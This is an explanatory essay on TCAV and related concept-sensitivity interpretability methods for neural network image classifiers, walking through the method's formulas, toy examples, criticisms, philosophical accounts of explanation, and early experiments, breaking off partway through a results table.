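# Do concept-sensitivity methods explain neural networks?

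## What concept-sensitivity methods measure, and why some say this is not explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights so that the network makes fewer errors. No programmer writes the rule that the trained network uses to tell a zebra from a horse, and people can't find that rule just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what such a network has learned and how it produces its outputs. In one of the field's approaches, concept-sensitivity methods, an analyst picks a property that people have a word for, such as "striped", defines it with labelled examples, and measures how much the network's output depends on it.

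The best known of these methods is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as an alternative to saliency maps, which colour each pixel of a picture by how strongly the output responds to it. Each saliency map covers one picture, so a user who wants to know about zebras in general has to look at many maps and form an impression. The user also can't choose a particular concept to test. With TCAV, the user chooses the concept and gets one number for a whole class of pictures.

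According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), TCAV and the many related methods share two steps. They first infer how the network encodes a concept internally, typically as a vector, and then determine how the concept affects the output.

### Layers, activations, logits and probes

An image classifier passes a picture, as a list of pixel values, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer computes for one input is that layer's activation. The network then produces one number for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. TCAV works with logits. A higher zebra logit does not guarantee a higher zebra probability, because the probabilities don't change if every logit rises by the same amount.

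We can split the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part maps a picture x to an activation f(x), and the second part applies a function h that maps this activation to the logit of one class. If that class is zebra, the zebra logit for the picture is h(f(x)).

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding the shortcuts that networks rely on, counts linear probes and concept activation vectors as the two dominant approaches to concept-based explanation. Its literature review includes the standard warning that a concept can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't rely on it. The review discusses work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained probes that recovered concepts with high accuracy even when the concepts were irrelevant to the network's task. TCAV starts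 with a probe, then tests whether the logit rises or falls when the activation moves in the direction the probe found.

### From example pictures to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether "striped" matters to a network's zebra class. She collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" does not have to be one of the network's labels.

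She runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations. Each picture's activations form a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer. She trains a linear classifier on these points, for instance by logistic regression, to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The boundary it learns is flat, like a straight line across a sheet of paper but in more dimensions. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. She scales it to length one and calls it v.

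Next she takes a picture x of a zebra and asks how fast the zebra logit changes as the activation moves along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) ( h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ) / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

∇h is the gradient, the list of rates at which the logit changes when each number in the activation changes separately. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Kim and colleagues call S the conceptual sensitivity. Calculating it requires no retraining or other change to the network. Li points out in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* that the sign of S depends only on the angle between the gradient and the concept vector. S is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above. In a layer with many thousands of numbers, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a very small difference in angle can determine the sign.

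The last step turns many sensitivities into one number:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

The score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for size, but they say the simple count is easier to interpret across a whole class.

They acknowledge that any set of pictures yields a vector. A classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random photographs, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary will have a TCAV score like any other. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would allow. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance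 threshold stricter to account for testing more than one hypothesis, and discard the vectors that fail.

The choice of 0.5 makes sense because meaningless vectors score 0.5 on average. A meaningless vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. A single meaningless vector can still score close to 0 or 1 if the gradients for the pictures in a class are similar, so one training run can't show that a vector is meaningful.

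Li describes a variant that needs fewer runs. The analyst uses at least ten random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of vectors made with a random set in place of the concept set. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a set of recommendations for using CAVs, also describes the test as a comparison with random vectors. In a demonstration that Li reproduces, with ten random sets and 50 pictures per set, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed for the zebra class and "dotted" failed. A pass means that the scores are stable and differ from those of a meaningless direction, but it does not establish that the direction represents stripes. If most of the striped pictures happened to show fabric, a vector for fabric could also pass.

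Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs for concepts that overlap, such as brown hair and black hair, whose vectors will be far from perpendicular because both involve hair. The analyst trains the classifier to distinguish one concept from related concepts instead of from random pictures. Training it on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones, for example, gives a vector that means "striped rather than dotted or meshed", which is narrower than "striped". Many of their experiments rely on relative CAVs.

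The analyst also has to choose a layer, and each layer has its own vector and its own score. *Explaining Explainability* adds that the vectors for one concept in two layers may have different effects, that vectors for different concepts can be entangled, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. It recommends making CAVs for several layers.

### A layer with two numbers

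A small example shows what the score measures. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and that its average activation is (3, 1) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones. Instead of training a classifier, we can subtract the random average from the striped one, which gives the same direction if both sets scatter evenly around their averages. The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives v = (1, 0), so "striped" in this layer is the direction of a₁.

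Now let the rest of the network compute the zebra logit as a product, h = a₁ × a₂. The gradient is (a₂, a₁), and its dot product with (1, 0) is a₂. The sensitivity to stripes is therefore S = a₂, whatever a₁ may be. Here are five zebra pictures:

| Picture | a₁ | a₂ | Logit | S | Logit after a step of length 1 along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
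| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| E | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The mean sensitivity is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 5 + 0.3) / 5 = −0.86. A step in the striped direction raises the logit slightly for four pictures but lowers it so much for the fifth that the average falls. Concluding from the score that stripes generally help this network recognise zebras would therefore be correct for most of the pictures but not for their combined effect. The score would still be 0.8 if the four positive values were a thousand times smaller, because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity.

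Picture C has an a₁ of zero and a logit of zero, so the striped direction has added nothing to its logit. Its sensitivity is still positive, and it counts towards the score as much as picture A does. Li interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that the concept positively influences 80% of the predictions for the class. Strictly, the score is the share of pictures for which a little more of the concept direction *would* raise the logit. It doesn't measure how much the concept has contributed to the current logit.

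Sensitivity can also be zero when a concept contributed to the output. *Best of both worlds* (2021) attributes this to saturation, a problem TCAV shares with other gradient-based methods. Suppose a network's logit equals a₁ until a₁ reaches 2, then stays at 2. A very stripy picture with a₁ = 3 has a sensitivity of zero, so TCAV does not count it in favour of stripes, although removing the stripes would lower the logit from 2 to 0. On this analysis, a large derivative means that the gradient lines up with the concept vector, but it does not measure how much that direction contributed to the decision.

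### Moving an activation and changing a picture

Kim and colleagues describe S as the sensitivity of predictions to "changes in inputs towards the direction of a concept", but the formula adds εv to the activation f(x) and leaves the picture x unchanged. S can be interpreted as sensitivity to stripes in the picture only if adding stripes to the picture would push the activation in roughly the direction v.

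Changing a real picture to strengthen a concept may move the logit in the opposite direction from the one TCAV calculates. For example, a picture with activation (3, 1) in the network above has a logit of 3. Any change to this picture that raises a₁ might lower a₂ by the same amount, perhaps because bolder stripes break up the animal's outline and a₂ responds to outlines. TCAV moves a₁ alone, so a step of 0.1 leads to (3.1, 1), where the logit is 3.1, and the sensitivity is positive. But repainting the animal with slightly bolder stripes would lead to (3.1, 0.9), where the logit is only 2.79.

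In this example, no small change to the picture produces the activation (3.1, 1). Such points can easily occur in real networks too. Many layers, for instance, cannot output a negative number, so a step that lowers an activation from zero gives it a value that no picture could produce.

TCAV thus tests only the later layers of the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes it as replacing those layers with a linear approximation around each picture's activation. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes a variant that avoids this approximation by shifting the activation by a definite amount and recording how the later layers respond. The variant still leaves the earlier layers untested, and the paper lists the failure to account for their non-linearity as a limitation of any method built on CAVs. To learn how stripes in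 a picture affect the output, one would have to change the stripes and hold everything else fixed. The average change in the output is the causal concept effect, which TCAV does not compute.

### The objection

Limits like these have led to a more general criticism that concept-sensitivity methods explain little, because they expose no components of the network and can cover only a few concepts. Different critics make different parts of this argument.

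The complaint about components rests on a contrast between concept-based and mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the first as a top-down approach that starts with a concept and looks for its representation, and the second as "a bottom-up approach that studies the fundamental components of models". These components can be neurons, the connections between them, whole layers, or smaller patterns that researchers find within layers. A reader can't tell from a TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes which neurons detect edges, or which later ones combine stripes with a mane and four legs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that CAVs and linear concept classifiers do not in general provide causal evidence about a concept's role in the network's computation.

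That last judgement fits a bare CAV better than it fits TCAV as a whole. A CAV is the by-product of a classifier and has the weakness of all probes. The sensitivity S, though, correctly describes what the second part of the network would do if someone shifted the activation very slightly in the CAV's direction, so it gives causal information about that direction. The link between the direction and the word "striped" is still only correlational, because it depends on which pictures happened to fall on which side of a boundary.

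Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, describe an interpretation as a function from the space of a network's internal states to a space of human concepts, and they concede that this function "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts". Mucsányi and colleagues note that each concept needs its own set of examples, so TCAV "may not easily scale to many concepts". Li adds that more abstract concepts need more examples. A few dozen pictures may be enough for stripes, while "happiness" would take many more.

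More money and time could in principle solve that. A deeper version of the complaint is that a network may well rely on concepts that nobody would think to label. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and stress that it may have no natural description in human language. An analyst cannot collect examples to define a concept they cannot conceive of. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) similarly object that many methods for explaining already trained networks through concepts assume in advance what the concepts will be like, for instance that they will match human expectations. Newer methods try to find the concepts without labels. The most prominent use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn large dictionaries of recurring patterns from the original network's activations.

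The two-number example shows one definite sense in which TCAV might explain little. For a picture with activation (3, 1), the gradient of the logit is (1, 3). The concept vector for stripes picks out only the first entry, so stripes account for one tenth of the logit's total sensitivity at this layer, measured by squared length. The TCAV score gives no information about the other nine tenths. In a layer with 100,000 numbers, even 50 concept vectors span at most 50 dimensions. The gradient might lie mostly within those dimensions or mostly outside them, and the TCAV scores would not show which.

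Most of these critics stop short of saying that concept-sensitivity methods explain little. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues come closest, writing that concept-based explanations of trained networks are not always faithful to the network, and that a general understanding at the level of concepts remains an open challenge. They still use concepts, but build a network whose concept explanations can be traced faithfully. Barez and colleagues call methods such as CAVs valuable for auditing, for locating information in a network and for detecting problems early. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model responds to gender needs to test only that concept.

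### Finding a component for a given role

Those who make this objection assume that concept-based work and mechanistic work are separate, but some mechanistic interpretability researchers count concept-based work as a branch of their own field. They distinguish it by the order of the search. A researcher can take a network apart and look for the role of each component, or start with a role, such as carrying the information that a picture is striped, and look for the component that fills it. Training a probe is a search of the second kind.

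On this view, the claim that TCAV exposes no components is too strong. A direction in a layer can be a component as much as a neuron can, and TCAV produces a candidate. In the example with two numbers, the procedure correctly singled out a₁. The direction is only a candidate at that stage because the classifier chose it for its correlation with stripes in the example pictures. The network may represent stripes somewhere else, mix them with other things, or not represent them at all.

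In their survey, Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. Concept-based methods examine internals but typically don't intervene on them, which puts them in what they call a middle ground. These methods become mechanistic once the researcher adds interventions, such as steering (pushing activations along the concept vector during a run) or ablation (removing the parts associated with the concept).

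The table of five zebras shows what an ablation adds. Setting a₁ to zero in every picture makes every logit zero. Pictures A, B and E lose the small amounts that stripes had added to their logits. Picture C does not change, which confirms that stripes contributed nothing to its logit despite its positive sensitivity. Picture D rises from −5 to 0, so stripes had been lowering its logit. The paper on abductive and contrastive explanations extends ablation from single concepts to sets of them. It defines an abductive explanation as a smallest set of concepts that preserves the network's behaviour when all other concepts are erased from its activations, and a contrastive explanation as a smallest set whose erasure changes the behaviour. These explanations still depend on a list of concepts drawn up in advance, but they show what the network does without a concept, which a derivative at one point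 cannot.

By the survey's criteria, whether TCAV belongs to mechanistic interpretability depends on what the researcher does with the vector afterwards. An ablation shows that a direction matters and by how much. But a researcher can satisfy both requirements, and so qualify for the label, without examining how the earlier layers compute that direction or what the later layers combine it with.

### Two accounts of what explaining is

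The disagreement is partly about neural networks and partly about what "explain" means, a question philosophers of science have long studied. Two of their accounts of explanation are directly relevant to TCAV.

James Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation must show both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions. In his example, deriving an electric field from its initial and boundary conditions explains the field because the same formula gives the field that would have obtained under other conditions. The derivation can therefore be used to answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. Woodward developed this view in *Making Things Happen*, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes as holding that the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to causation and explanation.

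On such an account, explanations can be quite shallow. An equation that correctly predicts how much taller a plant would have grown with more water and fertiliser helps explain its height, even though the equation is not a law of nature, will fail if someone floods the pot, and includes nothing about roots or cells.

On the mechanistic account, which Carl Craver has defended in the philosophy of neuroscience, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism responsible for it: the parts, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. An equation that predicts the phenomenon correctly in every case may still only describe it.

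The zebra logit can serve to separate the two. It was the product a₁ × a₂. One network might multiply the numbers directly. Another might compute the sum and the difference of the two numbers, square both, subtract one square from the other and divide by four:

( (a₁ + a₂)² − (a₁ − a₂)² ) / 4 = a₁ × a₂

For every activation the two networks give the same logit and the same sensitivity to stripes, so their TCAV scores are identical. Adding more of the striped direction would also change the logit by the same amount in both. Craver's kind of explanation requires knowing how the networks differ inside, and no TCAV score at this layer could reveal that, however many concepts the analyst tested. Woodward's account has room for this knowledge too, since one can ask what would happen if the squaring step failed, but it does not require that knowledge for something to count as an explanation.

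On the mechanistic account, the critics are largely right, because TCAV supplies at most one labelled part and doesn't show how the parts are organised. On Woodward's account, the sensitivity S modestly explains the logit in terms of the activation, for small changes. The score explains less, because it gives only the share of pictures for which the logit changes in a given direction, and the case of 0.8 against −0.86 shows how much information this can lose.

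Most users, however, want to explain why the network calls the animal a zebra by pointing to the animal's stripes. Woodward's test of that explanation is whether the output would have been different if the stripes had been different. TCAV instead tests a claim about activations, and only experiments on actual networks can show whether the two tests agree.

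## The first TCAV experiments: zebras, captions and retinal scans

The direct way to test whether a classifier depends on stripes is to paint out the stripes in a photograph of a zebra and run the classifier again. Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) mentioned this option in *TCAV*, an early version of the paper on the method, but they expected it to require tedious photo retouching and proposed concept vectors as a faster and more general technique. They added the whole vector to an activation, or subtracted it, and counted the pictures whose class probability rose or fell. They admitted that this was "a bit ad-hoc", partly because the vector's length depends on how one trains the probe. In the version published in 2018, Kim and colleagues switched to the derivative and applied it to two well-known image classifiers, four networks trained on captioned pictures, and a network that grades eye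 disease.

### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

The two classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Kim and colleagues calculated scores at every layer of GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3. "Striped" scored as important for zebras and "red" for fire engines. These results are a useful first check, because a sound method should produce them. They are otherwise weak evidence, because nobody had established by other means that the networks use stripes or redness.

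In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but the significance test rejected the dotted vectors. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was the most important concept. An analyst who looked only at the raw scores could have concluded that dots help the network recognise zebras.

Kim and colleagues call the dotted result spurious, presumably because zebras have no dots, but they did not check separately whether the network responds to dots. The test shows only whether the scores are consistent, so a small effect can pass. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. An average score of 0.52 would then differ significantly from 0.5, before any correction for multiple tests.

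Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much of this inconsistency comes from the random pictures. Their test cases included the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" for the zebra class. They found that using ten times as many random pictures cuts the concept vector's variance to about a tenth. The TCAV score often keeps varying, however, and may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. This happens because some zebra pictures have a sensitivity close to zero, so a tiny change in the vector can flip their sign and change the score. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that averaging over several runs, as Kim and colleagues recommended, is the right remedy for unstable scores.

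For the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. They found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried. Google researchers had already noticed something similar with DeepDream, a technique that repeatedly alters an image to make a chosen part of a network respond more strongly. When they used it to draw a dumbbell, the picture included an arm holding it. Two quite different techniques therefore indicate that the network associates dumbbells with arms, and TCAV quantified what had been an impression from a picture. Neither result shows how often the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, which could be tested with photographs.

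The results on gender and race matter more, because neither network has an output class for gender or race. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the apron class. For ping-pong balls, Kim and colleagues compared vectors for Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian people, and their scores agreed with an earlier finding by Stock and Cisse that the class is closely associated with one racial group. These are good examples of how an analyst can use a few dozen pictures to test a suspicion that can't be checked with the training labels.

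The apron score shows that the later layers give a higher apron logit when the activation moves in the direction that separates pictures of women from the comparison pictures. It doesn't show that the logit would fall if a man wore the same apron. Pictures of women may also differ from the comparison pictures in clothing or setting, and the vector would include those differences. The score also can't show whether the association comes from the training photographs.

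To check that the vectors matched their labels, Kim and colleagues used them to sort pictures. For example, they ranked photographs of chief executives by similarity to "suit" and photographs of doctors by similarity to "lab coat". They also ran DeepDream on the vectors to draw the patterns each one responds to. Both checks would reveal a vector unrelated to its label, but they are less effective at revealing one that mixes suits with offices, because the two often appear in the same picture.

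In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, Kim and colleagues made two sorts of picture that fool the network, one from random noise and one from a non-zebra photograph with changes too small to see. The network classified both as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. Yet the distribution of TCAV scores for these pictures differed from that for real zebras, so the scores depend on more than the network's answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that an unusual distribution of scores might help detect such attacks, but they don't claim to have built a defence.

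### Cabs, cucumbers and wrong captions

In all of these tests, the right answer was either a matter of common sense or unknown. Kim and colleagues tried to improve on this with the caption experiment. They took pictures from three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. A network trained on these pictures can learn to recognise the object, the written word, or both.

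They used a probability p to control how useful the captions were. At p = 0, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" on it. At p = 0.3, each caption has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". (The paper first defines p as the probability that the caption is correct, but its examples only make sense if p is the probability of a replacement.) They trained four networks, each with a different p.

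Kim and colleagues then measured how accurately each network classified pictures without captions. A network should do well on these pictures if it had learned to go by the object but badly if it had learned to go by the caption, so they used this accuracy as an approximate ground truth. For the TCAV scores, they made an "image" vector for each class from pictures of that class, and a "caption" vector from captioned pictures in which they had randomly shuffled the pixels outside the caption.

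All four networks classified cabs well without captions, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in all four, including the network whose training captions had always been right. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose with the share of wrong captions in training. This is the strongest result in the paper because the two measures moved together across networks trained in different ways, even though accuracy comes from changing the input and observing the output, while the score comes from gradients inside the network.

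*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) makes it less surprising that networks trained on perfectly reliable captions would sometimes ignore them. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on artificial pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, each predicted the class perfectly. One property was always much easier to read from the trained network than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. Whether a network relies on the picture or its caption could similarly depend on which is easier to pick up for that class.

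However, the approximate ground truth can be wrong. A network might use the caption whenever there is one and the object otherwise. It would classify pictures without captions perfectly, so this test would count it as relying on the object, even though it ignores the object in captioned pictures. High accuracy without captions shows only that the object is enough for the network to classify a picture. Testing which one the network uses when both are present would require putting them in conflict, for instance by writing "cucumber" on a picture of a cab. The close match between score and accuracy is therefore good evidence for TCAV only to the extent that the networks don't switch between caption and object in this way.

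The concepts were also very coarse. Telling a whole picture from a written word is much easier than telling stripes from zigzags, so a method could succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Later researchers built tests with finer concepts and a better-defined ground truth.

### Fifty people and their saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test how well people can tell from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person did six tasks on a single network, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. The networks came from the two extremes, trained with captions that were always right or always random.

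In each task, participants saw four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, on a ten-point scale. They also rated their confidence. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. They were very confident in roughly the same share of wrong answers as right ones. Whenever one kind of saliency map led to the correct answer, the other kind did not.

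For cab images, participants rated the caption as more important than the picture to a network trained on correct captions. The picture was more important according to the approximate ground truth, and it also had the higher TCAV score.

This result is damaging for saliency maps as a way of answering this particular question, but it is weaker as a comparison with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues compared how 50 people interpreted coloured pictures with what a formula returned when given exactly the two relevant concepts. A fairer comparison would also apply a formula to the maps, for example by adding up the saliency inside and outside the caption area, or would show the TCAV scores to a second group of people. That group would probably have done well, because it is easy to pick the larger of two numbers, but this would have shown only that the scores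 are easy to read, not whether they are right. The 52% figure also rests on the same approximate ground truth as the rest of the experiment. If some of the networks relied on the caption when one was present, some of the participants' answers that were marked wrong were correct.

### Grading retinal scans

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is treatable but can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs in photographs of the back of the eye. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts to test a network that predicts the grade, and discussed the results with a doctor.

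At level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors look for at that level and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels that are typical of that level, scored high. But so did a level 2 sign, which the paper abbreviates to HMA and describes as aneurysms. Kim and colleagues connect the high HMA score with a known fault of the network, which often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to put less emphasis on HMA at level 1.

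The high HMA score at level 1 does not clearly explain the over-grading. It means that, for most level 1 eyes, moving the activation towards HMA raises the *level 1* logit. That effect alone should tend to make the network grade level 1 eyes correctly and mistake some level 2 eyes for level 1. For HMA to account for the over-grading, it would have to raise the level 2 logit by more than the level 1 logit. The level 1 score does not measure the effect on the level 2 logit, or the size of either effect. The score could still be a sign that the network doesn't separate the two levels well. But reducing the influence of HMA on the level 1 logit, as the doctor wanted, might have made the over-grading worse. TCAV cannot make such a change, and the paper does not report anyone trying it.

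In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) applied TCAV to another network for the same task. They used six signs as concepts, each with 45 pictures that showed the sign and 20 different sets of 45 that did not. They also balanced the other signs between the pictures with and without the sign, so that a vector for one sign was less likely to reflect another. At level 1, where the diagnostic criteria allow only microaneurysms, microaneurysms scored highest. At level 2, however, the top concept was IRMA, a blood-vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3.

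This led Storås and Sundgaard to recheck the data, and they found that several of the level 2 pictures contained IRMA. The network also graded several level 3 eyes as level 2. We'd expect this if IRMA raises the level 2 logit, because eyes with IRMA would then tend to be graded level 2, including some that belong at level 3. Storås and Sundgaard say only that the score partly explains the mistake, which seems right, since they did not remove the influence of IRMA and count the mistakes again.

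Both studies judge the scores mostly by whether they agree with medical practice. Agreement is reassuring to a doctor deciding whether to use the network, but it is poor evidence that TCAV describes the network correctly. A network can grade correctly in a way no doctor would, and a method that always returned the textbook answer would hide this. Disagreements are more informative because they point to something in the data or the errors that can be checked.

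### Where a concept can be read, and where a network uses it

Kim and colleagues also proposed using the probes to find where a network learns each concept. They plotted each probe's accuracy at each layer on pictures it was not trained on. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose in the higher layers for more abstract ones such as people and objects. The researchers took this as confirmation of the common view that early layers detect simple things like edges and later layers combine them into complex ones, though they describe the accuracy only as an approximate lower bound on where a concept is learned.

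The idea of comparing probes across layers came from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They found that linear separability rises steadily with depth. They explained this by the fact that the last layer is trained to separate the classes with flat boundaries, so the layers before it gradually arrange the activations to make this possible.

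A rise in accuracy at a layer doesn't mean that information about the concept first appears there. In an ordinary layered network, each layer is computed only from the previous layer's numbers, so it can't add information about the picture, only put existing information in a more convenient form. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a concept is present when the two are equal. The four possible activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with the concept, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) without it. No straight line classifies more than three of the four correctly. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, so a linear probe there gets all four right. A more flexible probe could have done so from the first layer. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy may mean only that the probe was too simple.

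High accuracy doesn't mean that the network has learned the concept. Hermann and Lampinen also trained probes on untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and from the more modern ResNet-50. Shape and texture were readable well above chance. Probes might therefore show high accuracy for colour at every layer even if the network has learned nothing. One remedy is to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results. When Hermann and Lampinen did this, they found that training had made the property a network needed for its task easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. Training had made the other properties harder to read but hadn't removed them.

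A concept that can be read from a network's layers does not have to influence its output. AlexNet tends to classify objects by texture when texture and shape disagree, but *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on the network's convolutional layers recovered shape more accurately than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. Someone judging by probe accuracy would have wrongly expected AlexNet to favor shape.

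Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in a picture, then tested both whether probes could read the count from its activations and whether those activations affected its answer. The model keeps a separate activation for each patch of the picture and one more, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. To test for an effect, they copied activations from a run on one picture into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. A probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. For patches with objects in them, the count was hard to read in the middle layers, yet copying one patch's activation there could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the count was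 easy to read from these patches, but copying their activations had no effect.

So probes can miss places that matter as well as point to ones that don't. The network is small and the task artificial, but *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found the same mismatch in how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe detected that expertise best at layer 8, where intervening had no effect on the output, and the model began to use this information only near layer 36.

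TCAV scores are better than probe accuracy for testing whether a network uses a concept, because they depend on what the later layers do with the concept's direction. In GoogLeNet, stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the race concept's influence on the ping-pong ball score grew towards the output. But changes in score between layers are hard to interpret because each layer has its own vector. *Explaining Explainability* calls a concept's vectors from two layers consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activation has the same effect, for every input, as adding the second to the later layer's activation. Its experiments on artificial pictures and ImageNet provide evidence against this consistency. When a score rises between two layers, the network may depend more on the concept at the second layer, or the second probe may have found a direction with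 a somewhat different meaning.

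## Coloured bars and restaurant reviews: comparing the score with a concept's causal effect

Changing the concept in the picture itself would have given Kim and colleagues a result to compare with TCAV's score, but they decided against it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, using pictures they could redraw. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, was a co-author.

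### Setting a concept and observing it

For a concept c that is either present (1) or absent (0), Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

Here f(x) is the whole network's output for picture x, such as the probability of one class, and E is the average over pictures. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation from causal inference, and it means that somebody sets the concept to the given value and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Without it, the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen not to.

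The two comparisons can give different results when a concept tends to occur with something else that affects the output, a problem statisticians call confounding. Goyal and colleagues imagine a collection of photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A network could recognise bicycles without using cars and still give photographs with cars a higher bicycle probability on average, because more of them contain a bicycle. Erasing the cars would leave its outputs almost unchanged.

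The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing any other. Goyal and colleagues note that this may be impossible if two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on how one changes the concept. Pasting the same cut-out of a car into every photograph may change the network's output differently from photographing the street again with a car parked there, so "car" has no single causal effect on a network.

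### Coloured bars

Each picture in Goyal and colleagues' simplest dataset contains one bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green. They trained networks to classify the bar's orientation. To find the causal effect of colour, they redrew the bar in each test picture in the other colour, with the same position and width, and averaged the change in the output.

When each orientation had equal numbers of red and green bars, colour had zero effect and also had no importance according to TCAV. Goyal and colleagues then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction whichever colour the bar had, so the effect remained zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

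They say this is probably due to the strong correlation between colour and class. That could happen if the pictures used to define the concept come from the same biased dataset. Suppose the layer has discarded colour and kept only orientation. A probe trained there to separate green bars from red ones can still be right 90% of the time by calling every vertical bar green. The vector labelled "green" is then the direction for "vertical", and moving along it raises the vertical logit for every picture, which gives a score of 1.0. The usual significance test doesn't detect this error, because every repetition of the training finds the same wrong direction.

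Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison on more realistic pictures. In one dataset, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object. In another dataset, networks classified celebrities' faces as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair. The table gives some of the results. The observed difference is the average output for pictures with the concept minus the average for pictures without it.

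| Pictures | How often the concept appears in each class | Causal effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (red) | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars (red) | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars (red) | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
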